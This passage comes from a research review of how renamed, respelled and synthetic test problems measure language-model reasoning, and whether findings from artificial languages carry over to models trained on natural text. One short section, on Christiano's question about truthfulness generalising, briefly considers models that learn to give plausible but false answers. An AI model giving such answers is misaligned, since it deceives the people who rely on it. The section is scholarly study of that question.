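Khouja, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *LingOly-TOO*, dealt with this by respelling the languages in 82 problems from the UK Linguistics Olympiad, a competition for school students. They swapped letters consistently throughout each problem, but couldn't choose the swaps at random. In Turkish, for instance, the suffix meaning "without" is *-siz* after *e* or *i* and *-suz* after *o* or *u*, and two other vowel pairs have their own forms. A respelling can swap one pair for another, but splitting a pair makes the pattern much harder to find. They therefore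 wrote rules for each problem by hand and used them to generate up to six respellings. Two medallists from the international competition checked a sample and confirmed that the same steps still solved those puzzles.

The best score fell from about 0.59 on the original problems to 0.48 on the respelled ones, where GPT-5 came first. Scores also fell on 2025 competition problems that the organisers had not yet published, so memorised answers can't be the only cause.

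As a control, Khouja and colleagues removed the information needed to solve the puzzles, then asked the questions anyway. GPT-4o got 8% of the answers right in the original spelling but only 2% in the respelled versions, while Llama 3.3 70B went from 5% to 3%. In one case, GPT-4o translated "A doctor went to Wales" into correct Welsh. This is direct evidence that the models got some answers right without using the puzzle, although knowledge of a language could also help in ways that this test misses, such as by suggesting which grammatical pattern to look for.

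### New names and numbers in school arithmetic

The best-known and most disputed test of this kind is *GSM-Symbolic* (2024). It turned 100 questions from GSM8K, a popular collection of school arithmetic problems, into templates and produced 50 variants of each with new names and numbers. Most of the 25 models did worse on the variants, though the drop was negligible for GPT-4o and Llama3-8b. Changing names alone made accuracy vary noticeably, and changing numbers made it vary more. *GSM-Symbolic* suggested that the models had limited ability to reason logically.

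Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the test on 20 of the models, all with open weights. Because 50 variants of one question are not independent evidence, they gave each template its own baseline difficulty and estimated whether being a variant changes the odds of a correct answer. The change was statistically significant for only 8 of the 20 models.

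They also found that the variants contain larger numbers than the original questions, so the sampler had made the arithmetic harder as well as less familiar. They measured number size by adding up the base-10 logarithms of the numbers in each question, so a question with 20 and 500 scores about 1.3 + 2.7 = 4. After they allowed for this difference, the effect was no longer significant in half of the remaining cases. For five of the eight models, the effect also lost significance under each of four other prompt formats, two of which asked for Python code instead of a worked answer.

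This weakens the original conclusion without refuting it. A drop that isn't significant may still be real, and 100 original questions are too few to detect a small one, since an accuracy of 80% on 100 questions has a standard error of 4 points. The re-analysis also left out the OpenAI models, and the open models are now old. Still, anyone who changes the numbers in a test should first match the new numbers to the original ones in size.

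### What an invented word changes

Even a consistent renaming can change how words are tokenised as well as remove familiar cues. A tokeniser usually keeps a common word whole but may split an invented one into pieces that rarely occur together. The Depo experiments showed that names spelled with several tokens can be enough to make a small model fail, whatever the task.

The pieces of an invented word can also carry meaning. "Blorked" looks like a past-tense verb because of its ending. Sometimes the whole word already has associations. PrOntoQA's "wumpus" is a monster from a 1973 computer game, and a standard AI textbook uses it in logic exercises, so a model's web training text probably already includes the word in that context. Random strings avoid this problem but don't resemble ordinary prose, and QwQ-32B apparently inferred from them that it was solving a known benchmark.

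A model's internal activity also reflects whether a name is familiar. In *Toward a Gricean Retreat*, Srinivas, Khatwani and Pacheco (2026) replaced the names in facts about real people, companies and products with invented names of a similar kind. They then trained simple classifiers to tell the two versions apart from the internal activity of Pythia models, which are open models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. For models with more than 2 billion parameters, the classifiers scored above 0.9 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Another language model had written the invented names, so the classifiers may partly have detected patterns in how it makes up names, but either way an invented name changes a model's internal activity before any reasoning begins.

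A drop in accuracy after renaming therefore has at least four possible explanations. The model may have lost a shortcut, or it may have lost useful knowledge that a sensible person would also have used. It may have had trouble reading and writing the new words, or it may do worse on strange text in general. Only the first explanation means that the original score depended on a shortcut.

### Controls for renamed tests

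PrOntoQA separates some of these explanations by varying the words and the facts independently. A tester can do the same with most problems by writing one version that gives ordinary words new meanings and another that uses invented words. If both versions are equally hard, unfamiliar tokens probably don't explain the difficulty.

Testers can check whether a model has trouble reading and writing the new words by asking it to copy them or to solve one-step problems with them. A model that fails this check cannot be expected to solve ten-step problems, and its failure on those is no evidence about its reasoning. It also helps to use many sets of replacement words, as Kharlapenko and colleagues did.

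An invented name should also be new to the model. Srinivas and colleagues checked theirs with infini-gram, a tool that counts exact matches for a string in a large body of text. They sampled 1,000 names from each type of fact, half real and half invented, and searched for them in The Pile, the only text the Pythia models trained on. Depending on the type, the median real name occurred 112 to 1,989 times in the training portion, and the median invented name 0 to 2 times. Some of the invented names therefore do occur there. A tester with fewer names could check them all and discard any that appear in the text.

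Such a search can miss familiar parts of a name, so a new combination of a common first name and a common surname will appear unknown. It also can't detect a familiar structure, which is how Gemini 3.1 Pro recognised Sokoban. Most companies don't publish their training data, so testers of their models can only search public collections and hope that these are similar.

Renaming can extend from single questions to whole collections of documents. *SynthWorlds* builds two sets of documents with the same structure of connected facts, one with real names and one with invented names. A model can use its background knowledge only on the set with real names, so the difference between its scores on the two sets estimates how much that knowledge contributes.

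### Abstraction through meaning

A model that does badly with unfamiliar words may still have learned something more abstract than a list of words. Two studies from 2026 used invented language to test this.

In *Examining form-based linguistic productivity in people and large language models*, Wilson and Frank (2026) taught people and models the verb "blorked" from active sentences (e.g. one thing has always blorked another), then tested both on passive sentences (the second thing has been blorked by the first). In one experiment, only white things blork and only red things get blorked, which fits no English verb. In another, buildings blork vehicles, which fits a few uncommon verbs such as "shelter". In the last, people blork drinks, which fits "sip" and "drink".

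In the first two experiments, every model was less accurate on passives than on actives, while people were not reliably less accurate. Wilson and Frank didn't run the third experiment with people. When the sentences described people blorking drinks, BERT did as well on passives as on actives and Llama 3.2 1B did better on them, but GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and OLMo 2 1B still did worse. Wilson and Frank conclude that the models extend a new verb by treating it like a familiar one with a similar meaning, whereas people can use the grammatical pattern alone.

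They controlled for some of the problems with invented words. BERT received "blorked" as a single new token with a random embedding, so its failures can't be explained by the word being split oddly or by associations with the word's parts. They also repeated the experiments with ten other invented verbs. Several models that had failed with "blorked" in the drinks experiment succeeded with one of the others, which is another reason not to trust results from a single invented word. But the largest model had only 2.8 billion parameters, and the human results exclude people who failed to learn the active sentences.

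*LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues, 2026) gave larger models written descriptions of fictional languages, with no examples. The correct output was deliberately unlike ordinary text. In one task, the prompt listed pairs of letters that are rare in English and told the model to write a story in a language built from them. A control prompt contained the same list but asked for an ordinary English story. If models merely repeat what they have just read, the two stories should look alike. In GPT-4o's typical response, the rare pairs made up 57% of all letter pairs under the first prompt and 0.2% under the control. For the weakest model, a version of Llama without instruction tuning, the two conditions did not differ reliably.

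Some models also produced exact translations into a language that shared no characters with the prompt. Zimmerman and colleagues searched eight training collections for 19 strings from their prompts and answers and found only one, in unrelated contexts. They conclude that the models formed abstractions from the meaning of the instructions. The evidence supports this, but the standard was modest, because they counted movement in the right direction as success. One test of the translations was whether they were closer to the right answer than random strings were.

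The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Zimmerman and colleagues explained the rules in English, so their models could work from meaning, and Wilson and Frank's models did best when a meaning was available. Neither study tested whether current large models could learn a rule from its form alone, as people did with "blorked", so this remains in doubt.

### The persistence of words

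Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, found that shared words continue to affect how models represent sentences, at every depth of the network. They compared an original sentence *a* with a paraphrase *p* and a distractor *d*, which shares many words with the original but means something else. A layer passes the test if

distance(*a*, *p*) < min{distance(*a*, *d*), distance(*p*, *d*)},

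that is, if the two sentences with the same meaning are the closest pair. Layers often failed, and although the later ones did better, the errors never disappeared. Models trained specifically to judge similarity were nearly perfect when the distractor changed only a name. They struggled when it changed an attribute, such as a colour, or changed who did what to whom.

These results measure distances between representations, not whether models answer correctly. One of the two measures represents a sentence as the average over its tokens, which naturally places sentences with the same words close together. A model could still pick out the one difference that matters and answer correctly. But the results do show that abstraction doesn't replace information about the words, and that systems that search for documents by distance can mistake similar wording for similar meaning.

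Kharlapenko and colleagues found both effects in a single model. As QwQ-32B reasoned about Mystery Blocksworld, its representations of "attack" and of the other words for picking up a block grew more alike, levelling off after about 7,000 tokens. The researchers then inserted representations from late in successful attempts into the early stages of new ones, which raised accuracy by up to 10 points, from 33% to 43%. The model was therefore forming and using something like an abstract idea of the action, but the choice of words still made the difference between solving 5% and 47% of the puzzles.

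### People do worse too

Strange content also makes reasoning harder for people. Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2024), in *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks*, varied the subject matter of logic problems given to both people and models. Both were more accurate when the content supported the logic. They were more likely to accept an argument if its conclusion was believable, whether or not that conclusion followed from the premises.

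One of their tasks was the Wason selection task, in which you choose which cards to turn over to test a rule. Suppose four cards show A, K, 4 and 7, and the rule is that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. You have to turn over A and 7, but most people leave out the 7. Many more get it right when the rule is about something familiar, such as the minimum age for drinking beer. The large models also did better with realistic rules. However, they did much better than people on this task overall and made different mistakes, so similar content effects in models and people may not come from the same process.

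A drop in a model's score doesn't prove that it can't reason, just as a similar drop on the Wason task doesn't prove that people can't. But the similarity doesn't show that the model reasons without shortcuts, since people may be using shortcuts too. Human results are more useful for estimating how much harder the new wording makes a problem. Khouja and colleagues randomly assigned 172 people to original or respelled versions of linguistics puzzles. Performance was 5.7% lower on the respelled ones, even though the participants had no knowledge of the languages to rely on in either version. Unfamiliar spelling may therefore also account for part of the models' drop from 0.59 to 0.48. How large a part is uncertain, because the trial used only six fairly easy problems, while the models answered all 82.

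## Whether findings hold for models trained on natural text

The tests with renamed and respelled problems used models already trained on natural text. Most of the earlier findings about synthetic languages come from models trained only on those languages, so showing that the findings also hold for models trained on natural text requires further evidence.

The evidence needed to show that a finding holds for models trained on natural text depends on the kind of finding. Some experiments rank architectures by how well they learn a task, and a ranking can hold on natural text even if every score changes. Others measure the effect of a change in the training data. An experiment may also identify the mechanism a network uses, but a model trained on natural text could give the same answers without that mechanism. Claims that a type of network cannot learn a task are the easiest to refute, because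 a single success is enough.

Some researchers doubted early on that findings from synthetic languages would carry over to natural language. In *Towards Ecologically Valid Research on Language User Interfaces*, de Vries, Bahdanau and Manning (2020) argued that, for practical systems such as voice assistants, generated language either covers little of what people say or becomes unnatural when it covers more. They accepted that artificial tasks could help researchers develop new ideas about learning, but thought such tasks unsuitable for incremental work because it is unclear how a small improvement would transfer to a real application.

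### Early tests of architecture rankings

Liu, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Do Question Answering Modeling Improvements Hold Across Benchmarks?*, compared 20 methods for answering questions about a passage, ten of them pretrained on natural text. They trained and tested every method separately on 32 benchmarks, then checked whether the benchmarks ranked the methods alike. One of their measures was Kendall's τ:

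τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Twenty methods make 190 pairs. At a τ of 0.8, their rough threshold for high agreement, two benchmarks rank 171 pairs in the same order and 19 in the opposite order.

One study compared several synthetic benchmarks with SQuAD, a set of questions that people wrote about Wikipedia passages. bAbI, an older collection of generated stories with questions, did a poor job of ranking question-answering methods because most of them scored either nearly 100% or close to chance on its tasks.

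Liu and colleagues then built two synthetic benchmarks. In the first, each passage is 150 random words. The question is a short stretch of the passage with the answer hidden, some words dropped or replaced by related ones, and the order slightly scrambled. A method only has to find the closest match. This benchmark ranked the methods without pretraining much as SQuAD did, but pretraining gave no advantage on it. Replacing the random words with real Wikipedia passages didn't help, since τ among the pretrained methods was still −0.19.

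The second benchmark joins facts from Wikidata, a public database, as in "Mae Jemison birthplace Decatur". Its questions may use a different name for the same thing, reverse a relation, or replace NASA with "space agency". Its results agreed with SQuAD's for both groups of methods, although neither its passages nor its questions are natural language. When Liu and colleagues removed the alternative names, every method scored almost perfectly, so the scores again could not be used to rank the methods.

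A synthetic benchmark evidently doesn't have to look natural to rank methods correctly, but it has to require similar skills and be hard enough to separate the methods. This evidence is weaker than a successful prediction, because Liu and colleagues already knew the rankings on natural data when they designed the second benchmark. A high τ is also easier to reach than it seems, because every pretrained method beat every method without pretraining on SQuAD. A benchmark that reproduced only that split, and ordered the methods within each group at random, would have an average τ of about 0.53.

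Chaabouni, Dessì and Kharitonov (2021), in *Can Transformers Jump Around Right in Natural Language?*, asked whether a network that does better on SCAN also translates better. The best of their modified transformers had a learned gate on each attention layer and a learned preference for tokens at particular distances. It got 43.0% of the withheld "jump" commands right, compared with 3.4% for the standard transformer. On German-to-English translation, however, the two were nearly equal, scoring 34.66 and 34.64 respectively on BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation.

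The modified version did help where training data was scarce. Its scores for translation between English and Nepali or Sinhala were 3.6% to 13.1% higher, though from a low base (4.43 rose to 5.01 for English to Nepali). It also did better on a test that Chaabouni and colleagues modelled on SCAN but built from European Parliament proceedings. They filtered the training text so that eight nouns each occurred with only one adjective. French puts some adjectives before the noun and others after it. "Solution", for instance, occurred only with "permanent", which follows the noun. When a test sentence called for "bonne solution" ("good solution"), the standard transformer wrote "solution adéquate", which keeps the familiar order but changes the adjective. The modified transformer translated the phrase correctly, and over 659 test sentences it produced the right noun and adjective 14% more often.

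SCAN was still an unreliable guide to model design. Another version of the transformer, with attention limited to a fixed distance, got 33.6% of the "jump" commands right, ten times the standard transformer's score, but did worse than the standard transformer on all four low-data translation tasks. Chaabouni and colleagues therefore advise using SCAN only alongside a test of ordinary translation.

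### Canon layers

The strongest case for synthetic languages as predictors comes from Parts 4.1 and 4.2 of *Physics of Language Models*. Part 4.1 starts from a problem with small experiments on natural text. At 1.3 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, a common size for academic work, a different random seed can move accuracy by 2–4%, which is more than many architectural changes do. *Physics of Language Models* therefore compares architectures on five synthetic tasks, using models with fewer than 100 million parameters:

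- **Depo:** follow a chain of links for a given number of steps
- **Brevo:** list everything that an item depends on, in a valid order
- **Capo:** store facts from invented biographies, measured in bits per parameter
- **Mano:** evaluate nested arithmetic expressions modulo 23 from memorised tables
- **Lano:** learn a language with hierarchical structure

The model has to answer without writing out intermediate steps. The training data always include problems of intermediate difficulty, because a model that sees only one-step and three-step problems may learn the harder ones late and unpredictably.

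The main product of these experiments was the *Canon layer*, the small added layer that enabled a transformer to follow 16 steps on Depo2. A transformer normally moves information between tokens only through attention, even when a token just needs to know what came immediately before it. A Canon layer supplies this directly. It adds a weighted sum of the current token's representation and the three before it:

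*h*′ₜ = *h*ₜ + *w*₀ ⊙ *h*ₜ + *w*₁ ⊙ *h*ₜ₋₁ + *w*₂ ⊙ *h*ₜ₋₂ + *w*₃ ⊙ *h*ₜ₋₃

Here *h*ₜ is the list of numbers that represents the token at position *t*, the *w*s are learned weights, and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. The name comes from the musical canon, in which a melody returns after a delay.

Suppose a text contains "A B" and later another "A", after which the model should predict "B". At the second "A", the model has to find a token that came after an earlier "A". A Canon layer can mark "B" as following an "A", which leaves attention free for the long-distance search. Designers can insert the layer at up to four points in each block of the network, and all four together add at most 0.15% to the parameters of the transformers in Part 4.2.

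Part 4.1 also covers *linear models*, which replace attention with a fixed-size memory that they update at every token. The simplest one, gated linear attention (GLA), lets old contents fade and adds new ones. Gated DeltaNet also corrects what is already stored, and Mamba2 uses a more elaborate update. On the synthetic tasks, linear models stored about 40% more knowledge per parameter than transformers, but transformers could follow two to four times as many steps. Canon layers brought GLA up to the level of the more elaborate designs.

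### Predictions and outcomes at larger scale

Part 4.2 of *Physics of Language Models* tests these findings in 64 training runs, using models of 1.3 to 8 billion parameters and 1 to 2 trillion tokens of web text. An 8-billion-parameter run cost about $100,000. Each model was trained at two or three learning rates so that a poorly chosen rate would not put the older designs at a disadvantage.

| Finding on the synthetic tasks | 1.3 billion parameters, 100 billion tokens | 1.3–8 billion parameters, 1–2 trillion tokens |
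|---|---|---|
| Canon layers improve transformers | No clear gain | Gain in every matched comparison |
| They help GLA most, then Gated DeltaNet, then Mamba2 | Not visible | Same order at 1.3 and 8 billion, but not at 3 billion |
| With them, GLA matches Gated DeltaNet and beats Mamba2 | Differences within noise | Confirmed on the benchmark average |
| Linear models are worse at retrieving information from the text | Less convincing gap | Clear gap at every size |
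| Linear models learn multi-step retrieval more slowly | All models failed at two steps | Nearly all models still close to chance |

Part 4.2 counts the second row as a success at every size, and the training losses follow the predicted order. But at 3 billion parameters, Mamba2 gained 1.2 points on the benchmark average, the same as GLA and more than Gated DeltaNet, which gained 0.5.

The result is clearest for transformers. The next table gives the average score on 13 benchmarks and the score on one of them, MMLU, a broad test of knowledge and problem solving.

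| Parameters and tokens | Average, standard | Average, with Canon | MMLU, standard | MMLU, with Canon | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion, 1 trillion | 57.7 | 58.9 | 44.5 | 47.0 | 25.5% |
| 1.3 billion, 2 trillion | 57.7 | 58.7 | 45.5 | 46.8 | 36.7% |
| 3 billion, 1 trillion | 62.3 | 63.8 | 53.2 | 56.1 | 32.0% |
| 8 billion, 1 trillion | 66.9 | 67.7 | 60.6 | 62.4 | 27.7% |

The gains are small but consistent. In each setting, both Canon runs had a higher average than either standard run.

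The last column comes from the training curves. If the standard model reaches its final MMLU score after *T* tokens and the Canon model first reaches that score after *t* tokens, the saving is 1 − *t*/*T*. At 8 billion parameters it is 27.7%, which Part 4.2 rounds to 30%. Moving the target score up or down by one point gives savings between 26.5% and 33.9%. The saving applies to MMLU and may differ for other skills. The Canon models also use positional encoding, which tells a transformer where each token is, on only a quarter of the usual dimensions, so the saving reflects both changes. An optimised version of the Canon model takes 2–3% longer per training step.

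Zeyuan Allen-Zhu wrote both papers alone. The first version of Part 4.1 appeared in May 2025 and the trained transformers from Part 4.2 in July, so the prediction about transformers was public before the outcome. The timing is less clear for Gated DeltaNet, which Part 4.1 did not include until a later version. Allen-Zhu has released the code and results for all 64 runs and the weights of the transformers, so others can check them.

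Outside evidence mostly points the same way but is much weaker. Forgather, a software project for training models, added Canon layers to a transformer with 4 million parameters and trained it on simple stories. Error on held-out text fell from 1.301 to 1.226, though the model processed 22% fewer tokens per second. A larger run, described in Forgather's *Custom Canon (Canon-A + NoPE + QK-Norm)*, went less well. It kept only the Canon layer before attention and dropped positional encoding, but it also used a learning rate tuned for the standard model.

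Some companies use similar layers in their products. In *Flipping the Script*, mlechner reports that removing all the short convolutions (the type of operation a Canon layer uses) from LFM2, a family of models designed to run on small devices, significantly lowered scores on some internal evaluations. This supports the idea that models need some direct mixing of nearby tokens, but mlechner adds that other kinds of local mixing might work as well. Inkling, a model from Thinking Machines Lab with about a trillion parameters, has four short convolutions per layer, according to the vLLM project, which makes software for running models. Adoption alone doesn't show that the layers help, and Raschka, who writes about model architectures, has asked for controlled comparisons of Inkling with and without them.

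### Skills that standard benchmarks miss

Almost all the linear models in Part 4.2 match or beat the standard transformer of the same size on the benchmark average. But the synthetic tasks had suggested that linear models would be worse at retrieving information from their input. Part 4.2 tested this by giving the models five people's birth years mixed with unrelated Wikipedia text and asking for one of the years.

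With no unrelated text, every model scored at least 99%. With 500 tokens of it, the transformers still scored at least 99.5%, while the linear models scored between 72% and 98%. With 2,000 tokens, the best 8-billion-parameter linear model scored 68.2%, while both transformers of that size scored above 97%. Limited memory capacity does not explain the linear models' lower scores, because each one's memory had far more room than five names and years require.

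A popular retrieval test does not reveal this weakness. The test inserts a sentence about a "special magic number" into a long text, and the model has to report the number. With about 500 tokens of text, every model scored at least 99.4%. The sentence stands out from its surroundings, which gives a linear model a cue about what to store. The model has no such cue for birth years because they blend in.

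Part 4.2 also has a two-step test. In a text of only about 100 tokens, it gives the birth years of three people, pairs each of them with a new person of the same age, and asks when one of the new people was born. Guessing among the three years scores 33.3%. Every model scored within five points of that except the transformers with 8 billion parameters, which reached about 50%. Most of their advantage disappeared when the test included 500 tokens of unrelated text.

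The synthetic tasks ranked transformers above linear models at multi-step retrieval, but natural-text training can neither confirm nor refute that ranking when nearly every model is guessing. Part 4.2 concludes that the synthetic tasks are the better instrument because they reveal differences that even a $100,000 training run does not. They are clearly more sensitive, but a difference that appears only in synthetic training is still unconfirmed on natural text. The largest transformers partly succeeded, which is at least consistent with the predicted ranking.

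The two-step scores also come from models that had to answer immediately, saw no worked examples in the prompt, and had no training beyond the first phase. The scores are little evidence about current assistants, which can write out their reasoning.

### Varied wording in natural text

The effects of training data are harder to check at scale, because natural corpora differ in many ways at once. The biography experiments suggest that a model can use a fact more flexibly if its training texts state it in several ways. Nvidia's web corpus Nemotron-CC comes close to applying this idea by combining quality filters with rewriting by language models. Part 4.2 repeats Nvidia's comparison of models with 8 billion parameters, each trained on a trillion tokens from one corpus.

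| Corpus | Rewriting | Average on ten benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-CC | Yes | 60.1 |
| DCLM | No | 57.0 |
| FineWeb-Edu | No | 53.2 |

These scores fit the prediction but don't isolate the effect of rewriting. DCLM beats FineWeb-Edu by 3.8 points although neither corpus contains rewritten text, so differences in filtering could also account for Nemotron-CC's lead of 3.1 points. The benchmarks mostly test general knowledge and common sense, whereas the biography experiments tested whether a model could answer questions about facts it had read as statements. A closer test would train two models on the same web pages, one with rewrites and the other with the originals repeated, and ask both about facts that occur only in those pages.

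Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, asked already trained models about the same fact under different names. They took 14,672 facts from Wikidata and found other names for each fact's subject in Wikipedia's redirects, which send a reader from "NYT" to "The New York Times", for example. This gave 15,888 pairs of questions that differ only in the name. They tested 13 models, including GPT-4o-mini and open models with up to 32 billion parameters.

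All the models sometimes answered a question correctly under one name and incorrectly under the other. Pythia-12B, for example, gave David Guetta's occupation as DJ but answered "actor" for Jack Back, his pseudonym. It also made the reverse error, answering "baseball" for José García Castro but correctly answering "soccer" for Pepillo II, another name for the same player. In a preliminary check with different questions, Pythia-12B was right under only one of the two names in 23.7% of pairs.

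Models handled differences in a name's accents, capitals and punctuation well, common errors less well, and alternative names and abbreviations worst, especially initials. Accuracy was higher for names that occur often in the training text, but it also depended on how often the person or thing occurs across all its names. Nishida and colleagues conclude that models neither store a separate copy of a fact for each name nor store it independently of names.

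This broadly matches the biography results, since in both cases a model can store a fact but fail to give it when the question is worded in certain ways. But Allen-Zhu and Li varied the wording around a fixed full name and never gave anyone an alternative name. Some of the failures Nishida and colleagues found may occur simply because the model doesn't know that Jack Back is David Guetta. Asking the model whether two names refer to the same person would separate the two explanations. Frequency is also confounded with variety, because text about famous people is both more plentiful and more varied. The study shows that wording matters in released models, but it can't show that more varied training text would have fixed the problem.

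### Learned mechanisms

Researchers have to examine the internals of both the model trained on synthetic language and the one trained on natural text to show that a mechanism carries over, because similar behaviour is not enough evidence. The group-algebra experiments suggest that giving symbols fixed meanings can by itself change how a transformer solves a problem.

Saparov and colleagues suggest that path-merging, the algorithm they found in their graph-search models, may play a part in reasoning more generally. If so, a model's representation of each fact would encode what the model can prove from it. To move closer to natural language, they wrote each link as a sentence, such as "If Alex is a wumpus, then Alex is a vumpus". Larger problems were again harder for the networks to learn. But these networks were also trained from scratch, so their knowledge still came only from synthetic examples.

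Using the same procedure to look for path-merging in a natural-language model would take a great deal of computation. The 8-billion-parameter transformers in Part 4.2 have 32 layers with 32 attention heads each, so a 128-token text involves about 16.8 million attention weights, roughly 170 times as many as in Saparov and colleagues' six-layer model. Testing each weight also means running a far larger network.

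Part 4.2 instead infers a mechanism from behaviour. When GLA and Gated DeltaNet both have Canon layers, their losses are almost identical throughout training, down to the small rises and falls. Part 4.2 suggests that Gated DeltaNet's correction step may mostly mix neighbouring tokens, which Canon layers already do. The similar overall losses support this, but the matching rises and falls are weaker evidence because both models read the same batches in the same order, and a difficult batch should raise any model's loss.

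### The prediction that scale would not give search

Saparov and colleagues also made a pessimistic forecast. They trained 14 copies of an eight-layer transformer at each of several graph sizes, and the share that learned the task fell towards zero as the graphs grew. They then kept the graphs at 31 points and varied the network's size. Larger networks improved faster at first, but the amount of training they needed to master the task followed no clear pattern.

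Written steps made the task easier to learn but did not remove the difficulty. In one version, the model had to continue a depth-first search, which follows a path until it fails and then backs up to try another. A three-layer network learned this at every graph size tested, though learning became harder as the graphs grew. Larger networks needed fewer examples but more computation overall.

They concluded that "future transformer-based models will not solve the search task with standard training". They allowed that much larger models, different architectures or other training methods, such as starting with easy problems, might succeed.

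The pessimistic forecast proved wrong for models that write out their reasoning. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved almost as many of Corrêa and colleagues' planning tasks as the best conventional planning program, even with every name disguised. Planning is a search through a graph in which each point is a possible situation, and with hundreds of blocks this graph is vastly larger than any that Saparov and colleagues used. Some planning puzzles can be solved without most of that search, however. In Blocksworld, for instance, a solver can put every block on the table and then build the required stacks. Developers of reasoning models also generally add reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, to next-token training. The forecast was about standard training, so the success of these models contradicts its general pessimism more than its specific claim.

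The evidence on immediate answers is more mixed. Vompa and Tammet's transformers, which answered logic problems without writing anything first, reached perfect accuracy on problems from an unfamiliar sampler once they had enough layers. Scale clearly improved single-pass search in this case, but extra layers helped only with proof training, much as Saparov and colleagues would have predicted. Saparov and colleagues also enlarged their networks differently, making them wider rather than deeper.

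Neither study used models trained on natural text. The closest evidence about such models comes from the two-step birth-year test, on which transformers with 8 billion parameters reached about 50%. Models of that size are a poor guide to what the largest current models can do in a single pass. A direct test would give current models Saparov and colleagues' balanced graphs and let them output only the next point.

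Networks trained on SCAN seemed fundamentally unable to use "jump" in new combinations until Lake and Baroni changed the training data. A standard transformer then got nearly all of those combinations right. A failure on a synthetic language is therefore good evidence about the training procedure, but much weaker evidence about the architecture or models in general.

### A question about truthfulness

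The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano asked whether a model trained to be truthful on one task, and only to give coherent answers on a related one, would be truthful on both. His example was a model trained to be truthful in English and then questioned in French. Wang, Westover and Zhao, in *Off-Distribution Generalization of Transformers for Shortest Paths*, studied a synthetic version of this broader question using graphs. They trained a transformer to give the distance between points 1 and 2 in graphs of 3 to 15 points. They then fine-tuned it to give the distance from point 1 to other points on the shortest path between points 1 and 2, but only in graphs of up to 7 points.

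The fine-tuned model still did this fairly well on larger graphs. Its average squared error was 0.10 for points numbered 3 to 7, which had appeared as targets, and 0.15 when higher numbers were included. For points that could lie off the path, the error was between 47 and 73. Part of that error probably comes from unreachable points, which count as very distant and never appeared as targets in fine-tuning.

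Wang, Westover and Zhao conclude only that it is hard to predict when a model will generalise, and their experiment doesn't support a stronger claim. Both phases of training rewarded correct distances, so the model never learned to give plausible but false answers. Christiano's question is about models that have learned to give such answers on one of the two tasks.

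## Whether training on artificial languages helps natural-language models

Canon layers came out of experiments on synthetic languages, but the large models that used them trained only on natural text. Pre-pretraining makes the artificial language part of the training itself:

1. A program generates a set of artificial sequences.
2. A model with random parameters trains on them briefly, usually by predicting the next token.
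3. The resulting parameters become the starting point for ordinary training on natural text. Some researchers reset the embeddings first, since the artificial tokens don't correspond to words.

To measure the effect of training on an artificial language first, researchers train a second model on the same natural text, starting from random weights. They train a third model on extra natural text in place of the artificial language, to test whether the artificial sequences matter or any extra training would help as much.

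### What the model sees first

The best-studied language for this purpose is *k-Shuffle Dyck*, which has *k* types of bracket. Every open bracket must close, but pairs may cross, as in "([{])}". In the related language *k-Dyck*, pairs must nest, as in "([{}])". Hu, Petty and colleagues (2025), in *Between Circuits and Chomsky*, generated *k-Shuffle Dyck* strings with 64 types of bracket, opening or closing one at random at each step. After "([", a model can't predict whether the next token will open or close a bracket, but a closing bracket must be ")" or "]". To predict well, the model must keep track of every open bracket, however far back it is.

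In a simpler task, called Set, the model removes duplicates. Given a random sequence such as "a a c b a b", it must continue with "a c b", which is each symbol once, in order of first appearance.

*Neural cellular automata* are more elaborate. Lee, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, start with a grid of 12 by 12 cells, each in one of ten states. A small neural network with random parameters computes each cell's next state from the cell and its eight neighbours, and repeating this produces a series of grids. The program cuts each grid into 36 blocks of four cells. Each of the 10⁴ possible blocks has its own token, so a sequence of 2,048 tokens describes about 50 grids.

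Every sequence uses a new random network, so the model has to infer the update rule from the earlier grids. This resembles per-sequence renaming, except that the rule changes instead of the names. Lee and colleagues argue that models can't use word associations as shortcuts here, as they can in natural text, because the sequences have no meaning. Other shortcuts can remain, such as copying the previous grid when most cells stay the same. Lee and colleagues reduce this problem by discarding any sequence that a standard compression program can shrink to half its size or less.

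### Early experiments

Isabel Papadimitriou and Dan Jurafsky tried an early form of this in 2020. They trained recurrent networks on sequences such as music or nested brackets, then froze everything except the word embeddings. They trained the embeddings on Spanish and measured how well the networks predicted Spanish text. Because the rest of the network was frozen, the experiment tested the structure it had already learned rather than providing a way to build a better model.

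In *On the Transferability of Pre-trained Language Models* (2022), Chiang and Lee trained small transformers to fill in missing tokens in about 100 million tokens of artificial data, then fine-tuned all their weights on six English tasks from GLUE, a standard collection of language-understanding tests. They assigned the artificial tokens' embeddings to unrelated English tokens, so no word meanings could carry over.

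| First phase | Average gain over no first phase (points) |
|---|---|
| Random tokens | −0.2 |
| Tokens with the same pair frequencies as English | +2.2 |
| Each number repeated immediately | +7.2 |
| Matching numbers up to 6 tokens apart | +13.5 |
| Matching numbers up to 128 tokens apart | +14.5 |
| Matching numbers in nested pairs | +12.0 |
| Text in Kannada, an Indian language | +14.7 |
| English text | +20.5 |

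Longer distances between matching numbers helped more. Nesting gave no advantage, which was an early sign that hierarchical structure might not be what mattered.

About two thirds of the 14.5-point gain came from one task, rating how similar two sentences are. Scores also rose a lot on QNLI, in which the model decides whether a sentence answers a question. Both tasks benefit from matching words, and practice at matching numbers may have helped the model do that.

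Chiang and Lee then tested whether the QNLI models had learned only to match words by giving them the same question twice instead of a question and a possible answer. A question doesn't answer itself, so the correct response is always no. The accuracy of the model that had started with nested pairs fell from 79.4% on the ordinary test to 1.0%, while that of the model that had started with English fell from 84.5% to 64.8%.

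Chiang and Lee conclude that models pretrained on artificial data are prone to learning spurious correlations. But the model with no first phase did even worse, at 0.1%, and the one that started with Kannada scored only 8.6%, so the artificial data didn't create the weakness. Something the artificial data didn't provide, probably knowledge of English, protected the English model. Pre-pretrained models may not share this weakness, because they go on to train on natural text.

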